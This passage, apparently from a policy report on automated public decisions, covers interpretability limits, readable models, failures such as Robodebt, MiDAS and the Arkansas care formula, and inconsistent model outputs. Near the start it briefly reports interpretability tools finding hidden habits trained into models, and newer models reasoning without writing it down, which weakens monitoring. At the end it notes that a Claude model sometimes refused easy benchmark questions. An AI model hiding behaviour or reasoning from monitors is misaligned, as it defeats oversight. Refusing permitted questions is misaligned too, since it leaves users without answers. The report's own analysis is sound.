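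This tool has not yet helped much to explain why an applicant was refused. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong language model three tools for reading internal activity, including this one, and asked it to predict which edits to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. It did no better with the tools than by reading the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. Only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour had a description that explicitly stated the cause. In a housing case, such a tool might show that a model had registered both a previous eviction and a low rating, without showing that the eviction had lowered the rating.

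The tools did better in earlier tests, where they helped find a hidden habit that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Such a habit shows up as something that doesn't belong in the conversation, whereas the cause of an ordinary decision is usually one of many facts already in the file.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that such difficulties, along with more urgent needs, led Anthropic's team to stop aiming mainly for a full account of how a model works. The team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating particular incidents. The tools that translate activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic uses, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.)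 reported a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that newer models can do more of their work without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. A public body that buys a more capable model could therefore get better answers but a less informative account of how the model reached them.

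Cammarata is less cautious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together, and that they can now understand most of the individual units even in very large language models. He works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, research will go faster, but single units may explain a decision no better than single questions explained a score from the 500 trees.

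### The case for a model people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that agencies should avoid these problems by not using unreadable models for serious decisions. She thinks explaining such models afterwards makes matters worse because it lets a bad practice continue. She recommends that agencies build models that are readable from the start, such as a short points table or a few rules fitted to the data. The calculation itself is then the explanation, so there is no separate explanation that could be inconsistent with it.

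*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, adds that machine learning developed on low-stakes problems such as recognising handwriting and choosing advertisements. It doubts that an unreadable model is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision and complains that most people never try to build a readable one. An agency can't claim that it needed 500 trees for accuracy if it never tested a simpler model.

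How much accuracy is lost by using a readable model depends on the data. In a well-known 2018 comparison, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used tabular data, meaning records with the same few facts about each person, to predict which defendants in a Florida county would be arrested again within two years. A simple formula based on age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, slightly more often than COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. A more flexible model with seven facts did no better than COMPAS. Using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here, perhaps because rearrest is so hard to predict that extra complexity helps little.

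One dataset can't establish a general rule, and Krishna and colleagues note that complex models often beat simpler ones. But the housing office can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a simpler model. Suppose the top 200 households on a points table fitted to the same records included 116 that later registered as homeless, against 120 for the trees. The difference of four households could easily be due to chance, and the council might reasonably accept it in return for reasons it could print. If the table included only 80, the trees would identify 40 more households at serious risk, and some of those families would lose their homes if the council insisted on a readable model.

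Rudin's argument can obscure a weakness of readable models. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly readable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. People who can follow a calculation won't necessarily question it, and a tidy list of points may discourage them from looking for what it leaves out.

Rudin's approach works best when somebody has already turned the case into a table. It is much less help with a doctor's letter, a grant application or 10,000 public comments. A short list of words, each worth a number of points, can sort such documents, but it will confuse "she can no longer climb stairs" with "she can climb stairs again". Researchers have had some success building small language models whose internal workings are easier to follow. But according to Barez and colleagues, a readable model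 would have to be far larger than an ordinary one to match its abilities, which is impractical for modern systems.

An office can sometimes limit the unreadable part of a decision to one step. A language model could read the doctor's letter, record whether it describes a medical need, and copy out the sentence it relied on. An official would check that sentence, and the 15 points would be added according to the published points table. Young describes a similar technique, in which a language model translates a question into a short computer program and the program computes the answer. Anyone who can read the program can check the second step, so only the translation can contain hidden mistakes.

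That arrangement requires someone to specify in advance which facts matter. It works for a medical need, which a letter either supports or doesn't. It works much less well for the merit of a history book, because a list of facts would leave out most of what an expert reader judges. To judge merit of that kind, an agency that uses a language model has to rely on claims it can check, edits to the prompt, and people who read the original document.

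## Fragility: errors when conditions or assumptions change

A council can allocate flats using a published points table that everyone understands and still give them to the wrong families. Any automated system depends on assumptions about who will apply, what their records mean and what the software does with those records. A system is fragile if it fails when one of these assumptions is false, whether because conditions have changed or because the assumption was never true.

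Three well-documented failures of this kind, in Australia, Michigan and Arkansas, involved systems that followed rules written by people. Learned models can fail for the same reasons, and for one more that comes from training.

### Four routes to failure

The applicants may change after the housing office builds its system. The office trained its 500 trees on households it had refused in earlier years. If a large local employer closes, many of next year's applicants will be families with long work histories who have never needed help. The old records contain few such families, so the model has little basis for scoring them. Prices can change too. In 2011 Idaho introduced a tool that set budgets for disabled people who receive care at home. The state knew it had to recalibrate the tool every year to keep up with the cost of care, but it didn't, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven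 Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020). The trial judge also found that Idaho had built the tool from a small, unrepresentative dataset, so it probably fitted some people badly from the start.

A learned model may rely on a pattern that held only in its training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the skin around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so ink in a training photograph was a strong sign of cancer. But patients who need a first diagnosis have no ink on their skin, because no doctor has judged their lesions yet.

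Sometimes a model predicts its target well, but the target is a poor measure of what officials care about. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) describes an Optum tool meant to find the patients with the most complex medical needs. The tool measured need by the cost of each patient's care. Chronically ill Black patients have less money spent on them than equally ill white patients, for reasons that may include poverty and poorer access to doctors. The tool therefore underrated their needs, and predicting costs more accurately would not have corrected this. Researchers calculated that removing the bias would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7 to 46.5.

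The software may also fail to carry out the rule that officials adopted. In the mid-2000s, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. As a result, the state denied some pregnant women Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes (Lecher, 2018, *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*). After the coronavirus pandemic, computer systems in 29 states and the District of Columbia did not properly evaluate who was still eligible for Medicaid. About 500,000 people lost their coverage and then regained it (Associated Press, 2023, *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half-million people after computer errors*).

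### What testing can catch

The housing office's test on 2,000 old records shows how well its model would do on similar cases, but little about how well it would do if conditions changed.

Suppose the office trains its model twice on the same 6,000 records, changing only the random numbers used to start training. In those records, households with rent arrears had nearly always telephoned the office several times. One model relies mainly on arrears and the other mainly on telephone calls. In the test, 120 of the 200 households with the highest scores registered as homeless, whichever model the office used. The office has no reason to prefer either model and picks the one that relies on calls. A year later it replaces its telephone line with a web form, and every household's call count drops to zero. The model now gives low scores to families in serious trouble, while the rejected model would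 have worked as before.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on the test records. They tested models that handled ordinary images, medical scans, text and patients' health records. In every area, models with matching test results behaved differently under new conditions, even when the researchers had varied only an arbitrary choice such as the starting random numbers.

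The skin-cancer program failed for a different reason. A model that ignored the ink would have done worse on the test photographs, so training produced a model that relied on it. In the housing example, a sound model was available and scored just as well. An agency can therefore sometimes get a sturdier model without losing accuracy, if it tests for more than accuracy.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of extra test, which they call stress tests. The office could compare the model's errors for different groups, such as large families and single people. It could change the test records, for example by setting everyone's telephone calls to zero. Or it could alter one irrelevant fact in one file and check whether the score changes. Setting the calls to zero would have quickly exposed the bad model, but somebody would first have had to suspect that calls mattered.

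All these tests can miss a badly chosen target if they measure success against that same target. Optum's tool could have passed a test on new patients in new hospitals, as long as the testers compared its predictions with costs. They would have needed a separate measure of how ill the patients were to find the mistake.

Wrongly coded rules should be the easiest mistakes to catch. Someone who did not write the software can work out a few dozen cases by hand, including rare combinations of facts, and compare the answers with the software's. Learned models lack this advantage of hand-written rules because there is no written rule to check them against. But no test before launch can catch a change that nobody foresees, so an agency also has to keep comparing the software's decisions with what happens to people afterwards.

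### Robodebt: one division, more than four years

Australia's government used a scheme commonly known as Robodebt to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to 2010-11. The scheme compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match, it often spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and treated the average as what the person had earned in each one. This method was inaccurate and did not follow the law on calculating income, according to the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

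Suppose a woman earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Her tax record shows $13,000 for the year, which averages $500 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden $6,500 of earnings while on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), she appears to have received $200 too much 13 times, and the government bills her for $2,600. She owes nothing. The average would have been correct if she had earned $500 in all 26 fortnights.

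Deanna Amato's case was very similar. She worked full-time for the first six months of a tax year, then stopped to study and claimed Austudy, a payment for students. Austaxpolicy carries her account alongside an analysis, prepared for the royal commission, of how many people had the steady income that averaging assumes. Among recipients with earnings, less than 3% of those on youth payments had a steady income, compared with around 5% of those on Austudy or Newstart, the main unemployment payment, and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. Most of the others had incomes that varied widely, with more than 80% having periods when their income differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight. Governments had contributed to this by amending the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work.

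A mismatch between tax records and reported income is a reasonable ground for asking someone for payslips, but Robodebt treated it as proof of a debt. The scheme cut back the human investigation that could have explained the mismatch, and notices went out without anyone considering the individual case. Healthed thinks the popular comparison with the aged care tool isn't quite accurate for this reason, since an assessor still visits when that tool is used.

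The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averages, about four and a half years after the pilot began in April 2015. Finding the mistake required no special access or expertise. According to Schneider in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the royal commission's report concluded that the scheme was known from its inception to be inconsistent with social security law. Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* states that public servants, community organisations and lawyers repeatedly raised concerns. That statement came from the party that had been in opposition at the time, but the commission's chronology also shows that the scheme continued for nearly three years after the criticism became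 public. The government did not admit that the scheme was unlawful until a test case by Amato in the Federal Court in 2019 forced it to.

By then the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, as The New Daily (2023) reported. The Australian Government's statement puts the number of victims above 500,000, perhaps because that figure includes people who received a notice but never paid.

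Robodebt's central rule was a single division that spread a recipient's annual income evenly across fortnights. Although the scheme often comes up in arguments about AI, it is therefore evidence about fragility more than about machine learning. Clerks doing the calculation by hand would have produced the same kind of false debts, though far fewer of them. Payslips from 100 recipients would have shown before launch that hardly anyone earned the same amount every fortnight. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that the agencies behind such schemes document the basis for their assumptions, which would at least give someone the chance to object to an assumption like "income is constant over the year".

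### MiDAS: silence as proof of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system looked for discrepancies in claimants' records, issued findings of fraud and collected the money, if necessary from tax refunds and wages. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed branching rules, called logic trees, that the agency had written.

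When an employer's wage records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, which she had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. If she missed the deadline, the logic trees required a finding that she had lied intentionally. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. Fraud requires intent, but the agency had given MiDAS no way to determine it.

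Failure to reply was a particularly poor sign of fraud because the questionnaires could arrive long after a person had stopped claiming. Patti Jo Cahoo received benefits in the first half of 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in 2014, when she was no longer seeking benefits and did not read everything it sent her. In May 2015 it found that she had committed fraud and charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved house before the agency sent her questionnaire in November 2013. Both women were responsible for keeping up with the agency's messages, but missing one did not show that they had lied.

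MiDAS also had a version of Robodebt's error. According to vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, it spread income earned during a quarter evenly over its weeks. Someone who earned $3,900 in January and February and then lost her job would appear to have earned $300 in every week of March.

The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from the state's first review, which covered 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965 of them (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). According to the Associated Press (2017), the computer alone had made the fraud findings in these cases. Brown and colleagues cite the 93% alongside a total of roughly 48,000 accusations, which makes it seem to cover more cases than it does. A later review covered all the fraud penalties from the period that claimants had not appealed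 (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| Review and type of case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings overturned |
|---|---|---|
| First review, computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, computer and then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The final review overturned about 70% of the findings overall. Findings that involved an investigator had a far lower error rate, but at 44% it was still very high, and staff who made fraud findings used the same logic trees as the computer.

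In most cases where a fraud finding was overturned, the agency said, the claimant had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, and so still owed money. A finding of fraud could add a penalty of four times the overpayment, as it did for Cahoo. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

The automated findings ran for 22 months. The agency's director switched them off around August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a later opinion in the same case from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that nobody had acted on his advice. An outside consultancy had also suggested that examiners review the computer's decisions. In November 2015, the US Department of Labor formally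 found that the automated findings broke federal regulations. Steve Gray, a claimant advocate who later became the agency's director, exposed the false findings, according to Bridge Michigan.

Bad data may have caused some of the errors. Government Technology reported that state officials would neither confirm nor deny problems in transferring records from a 30-year-old mainframe. But even with perfect records, MiDAS could not have distinguished someone who had lied from someone who had changed her address.

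### Arkansas: the wrong version of the formula

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their professional judgement to decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed at home. On 1 January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm. Nurses still assessed each person with 286 questions, but the algorithm now used the answers to place them in one of 23 tiers, with between 6 and 81 hours of care a week. Nurses could not move anyone to another tier, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). By May 2016 the switch had cut hours for 47% of people and raised them for 43%.

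The state said the old method allowed favouritism and arbitrary decisions, much as Australia's government later defended its aged care formula. Recipients replied that nobody had produced evidence of this. The cuts alone do not show which side was right, because a fairer method would also have changed many people's hours.

One of the people who lost hours was Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and bed-ridden, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube. The state cut her care from 46 to 35 hours a week, according to *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which sued on her behalf. In court, its lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Brant Fries, a professor who had developed this family of assessment tools, to work out a person's category by hand from an assessment. Fries looked through Jacobs's numbers, and after a break a lawyer for the state admitted that the software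 had used the wrong calculation.

Lecher reports that the software company had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes problems. Fries later told the state that this had adversely affected about 19% of beneficiaries. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the legal team that fought the cuts, puts the programme's membership at 8,000, so 19% would be around 1,500 people. The company had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which produced incorrect results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

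The company's president accepted that the cerebral palsy coding was an error, but said the company had believed it was handling diabetes correctly. Fries doesn't think leaving out diabetes was an error. New York uses the same version, and he called the choice between the two versions "very, very marginal", although his report found the other one a slightly better match for Arkansas. Even if he is right about the medicine, the state had cut people's care without knowing which formula it was using.

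The diabetes omission went unnoticed from January 2016 until the court case later that year, and in December 2017 an official believed the state was still not counting diabetes. According to De Liban, the cerebral palsy error was discovered after the federal ruling of late 2016, so it probably lasted at least ten months. Individual appeals did little to reveal either problem. Of 196 people who appealed before the federal ruling, nine won, most on procedural grounds.

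Fries needed only Jacobs's assessment and a little time. The state could have run the same check before launch on a few files for each major illness, and would probably have found both mistakes. The check would not have caught faults in the written rule itself. For example, one assessor correctly recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, and the software handled that answer as its designers intended.

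After further litigation over how Arkansas had introduced the algorithm, the state issued a new rule. The Arkansas Supreme Court then dismissed the remaining appeal as moot in 2019, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). De Liban told The Markup that a second algorithm, which replaced the first, removed about 30% of previously eligible people from the programme.

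### Unusual cases in newer systems

Nebraska allocates disability support with tools from interRAI, the nonprofit network of researchers behind the Arkansas assessment, but its staff decide some cases by hand. Nebraska DHHS's *interRAI Results* (2025) lists 250 of 1,461 renewals (17%) and 118 of 400 first assessments (30%) as needing manual review before a recommendation about the person's programme. Manual review is a sensible way to handle unusual needs if the right cases reach the staff, but critics doubt that they do. News From The States reports their complaint that people with significantly different needs have been placed in the same funding tier, and that the new system lowered funding by at least one tier for 17% of continuing participants. Some of those reductions may have been correct, and the state would need to follow up with the people affected to find out.

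A formula can also fail because an agency borrows it from elsewhere. Upturn's *Calculated Need* (2026) compares home care eligibility rules in five states and finds that someone who qualifies in one may not qualify in many others. States set these rules partly to control how many people are eligible. A state that copied its neighbour's software could therefore get results that suit its neighbour's budget instead of its own, even if the software had no coding errors.

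All these tools use rules that people wrote. Governments publish much less about how their learned models perform after conditions change. However, recent research shows that language models can still fail on an unusual case by following a usually reliable pattern. For example, Gemma misread the program with inputs named "max" and "min", and Karvonen and colleagues traced the error to those names.

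Language models have become much better at reading untidy documents, which gives them an advantage over a flowchart. A current model given the Arkansas assessor's notes would probably not rate an amputee with no foot problems as healthier than someone with sore feet. It could also compare a written rule with the code meant to implement it, and suggest rare cases for staff to work through by hand.

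A better model gives less protection when the false assumption is in its instructions. If an official told a current model to spread each person's annual income over 26 fortnights and list the overpayments, it could do the arithmetic perfectly and still produce the same kind of false debts as Robodebt. Its output might also include a warning that many of these people had worked for only half the year, but that would help only if someone read it before the debt letters went out.

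## Flakiness: different answers to the same case

A flaky system can give two different results for the same case, even though nothing about the person, the records or the conditions has changed. Robodebt was not flaky, because it calculated the same false debt from the same tax record every time.

Learned models and language models are flaky in different ways. The housing office's 500 trees give an applicant the same score every time the office runs them, but training the model again would have produced different trees, and she might have done better or worse under those. A language model can give her different answers when the office runs it twice on the same application.

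### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose the office again trains Version B twice with different random numbers, and the two resulting models do equally well in testing. Each model selects 100 of this year's 1,000 applicants, and 80 households appear on both lists. Each also selects 20 households that the other rejects, so the outcome for 40 households depends on which model the office happened to install.

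This is called predictive multiplicity, and Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of it. They start from the installed model, $f$, and a small error margin, $m$, such as one percentage point. Its competitors, $C$, are all the models of the same type whose error rate is at most $m$ higher:

$$C = \{g \in T : E(g) - E(f) \le m\}$$

Here $T$ is the type of model, such as all weighted sums of the same facts, and $E(g)$ is the share of past cases that model $g$ gets wrong.

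Ambiguity is the share of people whose result at least one competitor would change:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{\left|\{i : g(x_i) \ne f(x_i) \text{ for some } g \in C\}\right|}{n}$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of results that would change if the office switched to a single competitor:

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{g \in C} \frac{\left|\{i : g(x_i) \ne f(x_i)\}\right|}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $x_i$ is the record of person $i$, and the vertical bars mean the number of people in the set they enclose. Ambiguity can count changes made by different competitors for different people, while discrepancy counts only the changes made by a single competitor.

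If the office's two versions were the only good ones, both measures would be 40 in 1,000, or 4%. If there were a third, equally accurate version that dropped another 20 of the installed version's choices and replaced them with 20 households that neither of the others selected, discrepancy would stay at 4%, because switching from the installed version to either alternative would change only 40 results. Ambiguity would double to 8%, because 80 households would get a different result from at least one alternative.

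Real figures can be much higher. Marx and colleagues predicted which of 5,380 American defendants would be arrested again, using records that journalists had gathered to test the COMPAS risk score. The best weighted sum was wrong about a third of the time. Among the models within one percentage point of that error rate, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across eight datasets about rearrest and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

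All these models were weighted sums, so making a model readable doesn't remove the problem. The best model predicted that one defendant would be arrested again, while another with the same error rate, to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, predicted that he wouldn't. His lawyer could check every step of the first model's calculation without learning that the second model existed.

An agency also won't find most competing models by accident. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models by varying ordinary training settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, compared with the 44% and 17% they found through a systematic search. Comparing two versions, as the housing office did, therefore shows that some results are arbitrary but not how many.

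Multiplicity can be greatest where the outcome is hard to predict. When two yes-or-no models disagree about a person, one of them is wrong, so their disagreements can't outnumber their combined errors. Discrepancy is therefore at most $2E(f) + m$. With a margin of one percentage point, this limit is 11% for a model that is wrong 5% of the time and about 66% for the rearrest model. The limit for a model predicting future homelessness is probably closer to the rearrest model's.

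Some groups are more affected than others. For predictions of violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% among African American defendants and 37.2% among white ones. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extended the approach from yes-or-no predictions to risk scores and found a different pattern for rearrest, with 39% for African American defendants, 49% for white defendants and 98% for Hispanic defendants. These results don't contradict each other, because the outcomes and measures differ, but they mean that the housing office can't use other people's data to guess which of its applicants are most affected.

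### Finding the arbitrary cases

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) defines a measure called self-consistency for each person. To calculate it, the office would train many models on different random samples of its old records. An applicant's self-consistency is the chance that two of these models, picked at random, give her the same result. If 90 of 100 models select her and 10 reject her, 900 of the 4,950 possible pairs give different results, so her self-consistency is about 82%. If the models split 50 to 50, it is just under half, about the same as the chance that two coin tosses match.

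The approach treats the old records as partly a matter of luck, since a slightly different set of households could have applied in those years. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that summarises the work, reports that for some people in standard datasets, the results varied so much between models that the decision was effectively arbitrary. It also describes a method that combines many models and gives no result when it would be arbitrary.

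Somebody still has to decide those cases. Marx and colleagues suggest that an agency could give people the favourable result when good models conflict, or drop the system. The first idea could work for a decision such as release before trial, where favouring one person doesn't leave less for another. It can't work when there are only 100 flats to give out. If the office gives 80 flats to the households that both versions selected, 40 households remain for the other 20. Caseworkers could study those 40 files, or the office could hold a lottery. A lottery would be no less arbitrary than the choice of version, but it would at least be open.

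The agency can also break the tie with a second goal, such as equal accuracy across racial groups. This is worth doing if the agency cares about that goal, but more than one model may remain. In the rearrest data, 102 models were still within one percentage point of the best on both accuracy and fairness.

### Why a language model's answer changes

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "approve" has a probability of 0.9 and "refuse" has 0.1, about one run in ten ends in refusal. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable piece, so the same case should always get the same answer.

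In practice, an automated system can give different answers to the same case. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) points to a possible cause in how computers add long lists of numbers. They round after each step, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real machines round far more finely, but a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable words the model chooses, and the rest of the argument follows from that word. The order can change when a provider spreads the work over different machines. *STALE* (2026) also points to batching, in which a server handles several requests together. Outsiders can't confirm which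 cause applies, because the companies' systems are closed.

Providers also replace models. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026 and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An agency can also cause such a change itself by requesting the "latest" version of a model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did this in its main tests and didn't record which version had answered, although a separate check that day found only one in use. Old versions eventually become unavailable. When *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) tried to repeat an earlier experiment, two of the models returned only the error message "model not found". If a claimant's appeal comes up a year after her refusal, the model used in her case may no longer be available.

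### Repeated runs on legal and welfare cases

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested three leading models of 2024 on 500 legal questions. They drew the questions from federal appeals in which a judge had dissented, and summarised each case in five paragraphs with the best arguments for both sides. They asked each model every question 20 times with the temperature at zero. Claude 3.5 picked different winners across the 20 runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

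These percentages sound worse than they are, because a single odd answer in 20 counts as a change. If a model favours one party with a probability of 0.9, there is an 88% chance that 20 runs will not all agree, although two runs disagree only 18% of the time ($2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$). But the changes were hard to spot from the text. A legal expert compared pairs of answers that reached opposite conclusions and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave to each argument, so a losing party would have had no obvious mistake to appeal against.

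Newer models did far better on a more ordinary question. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used language models to repeat an experiment in which 61 American federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result in every case, so they weren't flaky on this question. The judges were correct 52% of the time, though some of their "errors" may have been a legitimate use of discretion, because half of the scenarios used a flexible standard. Changing which party was more sympathetic didn't sway GPT-5. It also hadn't swayed the older GPT-4o in a simulated war crimes appeal in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026).

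The two experiments differ in the age of the models and the difficulty of the cases, and both differences probably matter. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme deliberately chose cases that had divided judges, while the accident case had an answer the experimenters could define in advance.

Other work from 2026 supports the idea that flakiness is concentrated in close cases. In a small check for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller current models, made 82 grading judgements twice, and the two verdicts matched in 71. The same paper tested Jev, a system that outputs a probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes on one set of answers, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once, all in cases where the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. *Behind Aggregate Scores* had a language model choose between two other models' answers, and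 21.2% of the outcomes changed on an identical rerun. The researchers had picked two models of nearly equal quality, which made many comparisons close, and they expect a lower rate for an uneven pair.

Allocating housing often means choosing between households with similar needs. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, used the real records of 1,584 households seeking homelessness services in St. Louis. They asked a model which of two households was more vulnerable, repeated this for about 40% of all possible pairs, and combined the answers into a ranking. They did all of this twice for each of two models and three groups of households. The correlation between the first and second rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical and 0 that they were unrelated.

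A family could therefore have been near the top of one list and near the bottom of the other. The researchers used small, old models because they had to keep confidential records on their own computers, though a cautious housing office might face the same restriction. In a separate test, larger models compared ten pairs of households ten times each and mostly gave the same answer, so some of the instability in the rankings may come from combining an incomplete set of comparisons.

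A follow-up by the same team, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this is part of the explanation. Rankings from separate runs became more alike as the number of comparisons per household grew. More comparisons did not remove contradictions within a run, such as ranking household A above B, B above C, and C above A. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce this kind of contradiction in a quarter of all groups of three households, on average.

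The paper tested three small models on housing and on emergency-room triage. Qwen was always the most stable between runs but usually had the most circles, while Llama had the fewest circles on every dataset. An office that tested only whether its list came out the same twice would have chosen Qwen, and could have ended up with a stable list built from contradictory comparisons.

Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, tested seven more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the kind of question that Polish disability boards answer when deciding on benefits. Each model read 20 fictional case descriptions three times, rated how well the person functioned, and decided whether the person needed constant or long-term care. Putting the bad news first, or attaching a photograph of someone looking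 distressed, made no significant difference. But low ratings of functioning were not associated with more decisions to grant support, either among the models or among the 35 doctors and psychologists in the study.

That would be a serious inconsistency if it held for individual claimants, since someone rated as badly impaired should usually be more likely to get help. But the researchers seem to have compared overall ratings with the number of grants, and the groups were small, so they could have missed a real link. They also don't report how often a model reversed its decision about the same person across the three runs, which is the figure a benefits office would most need.

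### Wording and language

An official can unintentionally change a system's answer by rewording the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered a loss in 138 scenarios. They worded the question nine ways, such as "yes or no", "no or yes", or asking whether the model disagreed that the person was covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same judgement under all nine wordings.

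Most of these models were small, and the researchers chose models with little or no training beyond the basic stages. Some of the wordings, such as those that require disagreeing with a negative statement, would confuse people too. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, gave the same judgement under at least eight wordings in about half of the scenarios. Yet even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous in only a third of cases. The researchers warn that someone who wants a particular result could keep rewording the prompt until it appears. An official could do the same, and a file that contains only the last prompt would not show the earlier attempts.

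Current models seem less sensitive to wording. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna four versions of a prompt for labelling emotions in text. The model's overall score varied about as much between versions as between two runs of the same version. But an overall score can stay the same while individual results change, for example if one claimant's result goes from right to wrong and another's goes from wrong to right.

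The language of the question can also change the answer. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss ballot questions to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, but a Llama model did so on 58.3% and a Mistral model on 50.0%. A benefits office that serves people in several languages would need to test its own model this way before using the model. An undefined term, like "DEI" in the prompt about humanities grants, probably adds to all these effects because it leaves more cases open to either answer.

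### Humanity's First Exam

Public officials often need a system to do something easy many times without a mistake, such as reading a date from a form. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy. For one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers collected six answers to each question and calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

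The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When all 16 answers to a question had to be right, they averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind it on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, partly because Claude sometimes refused to answer.

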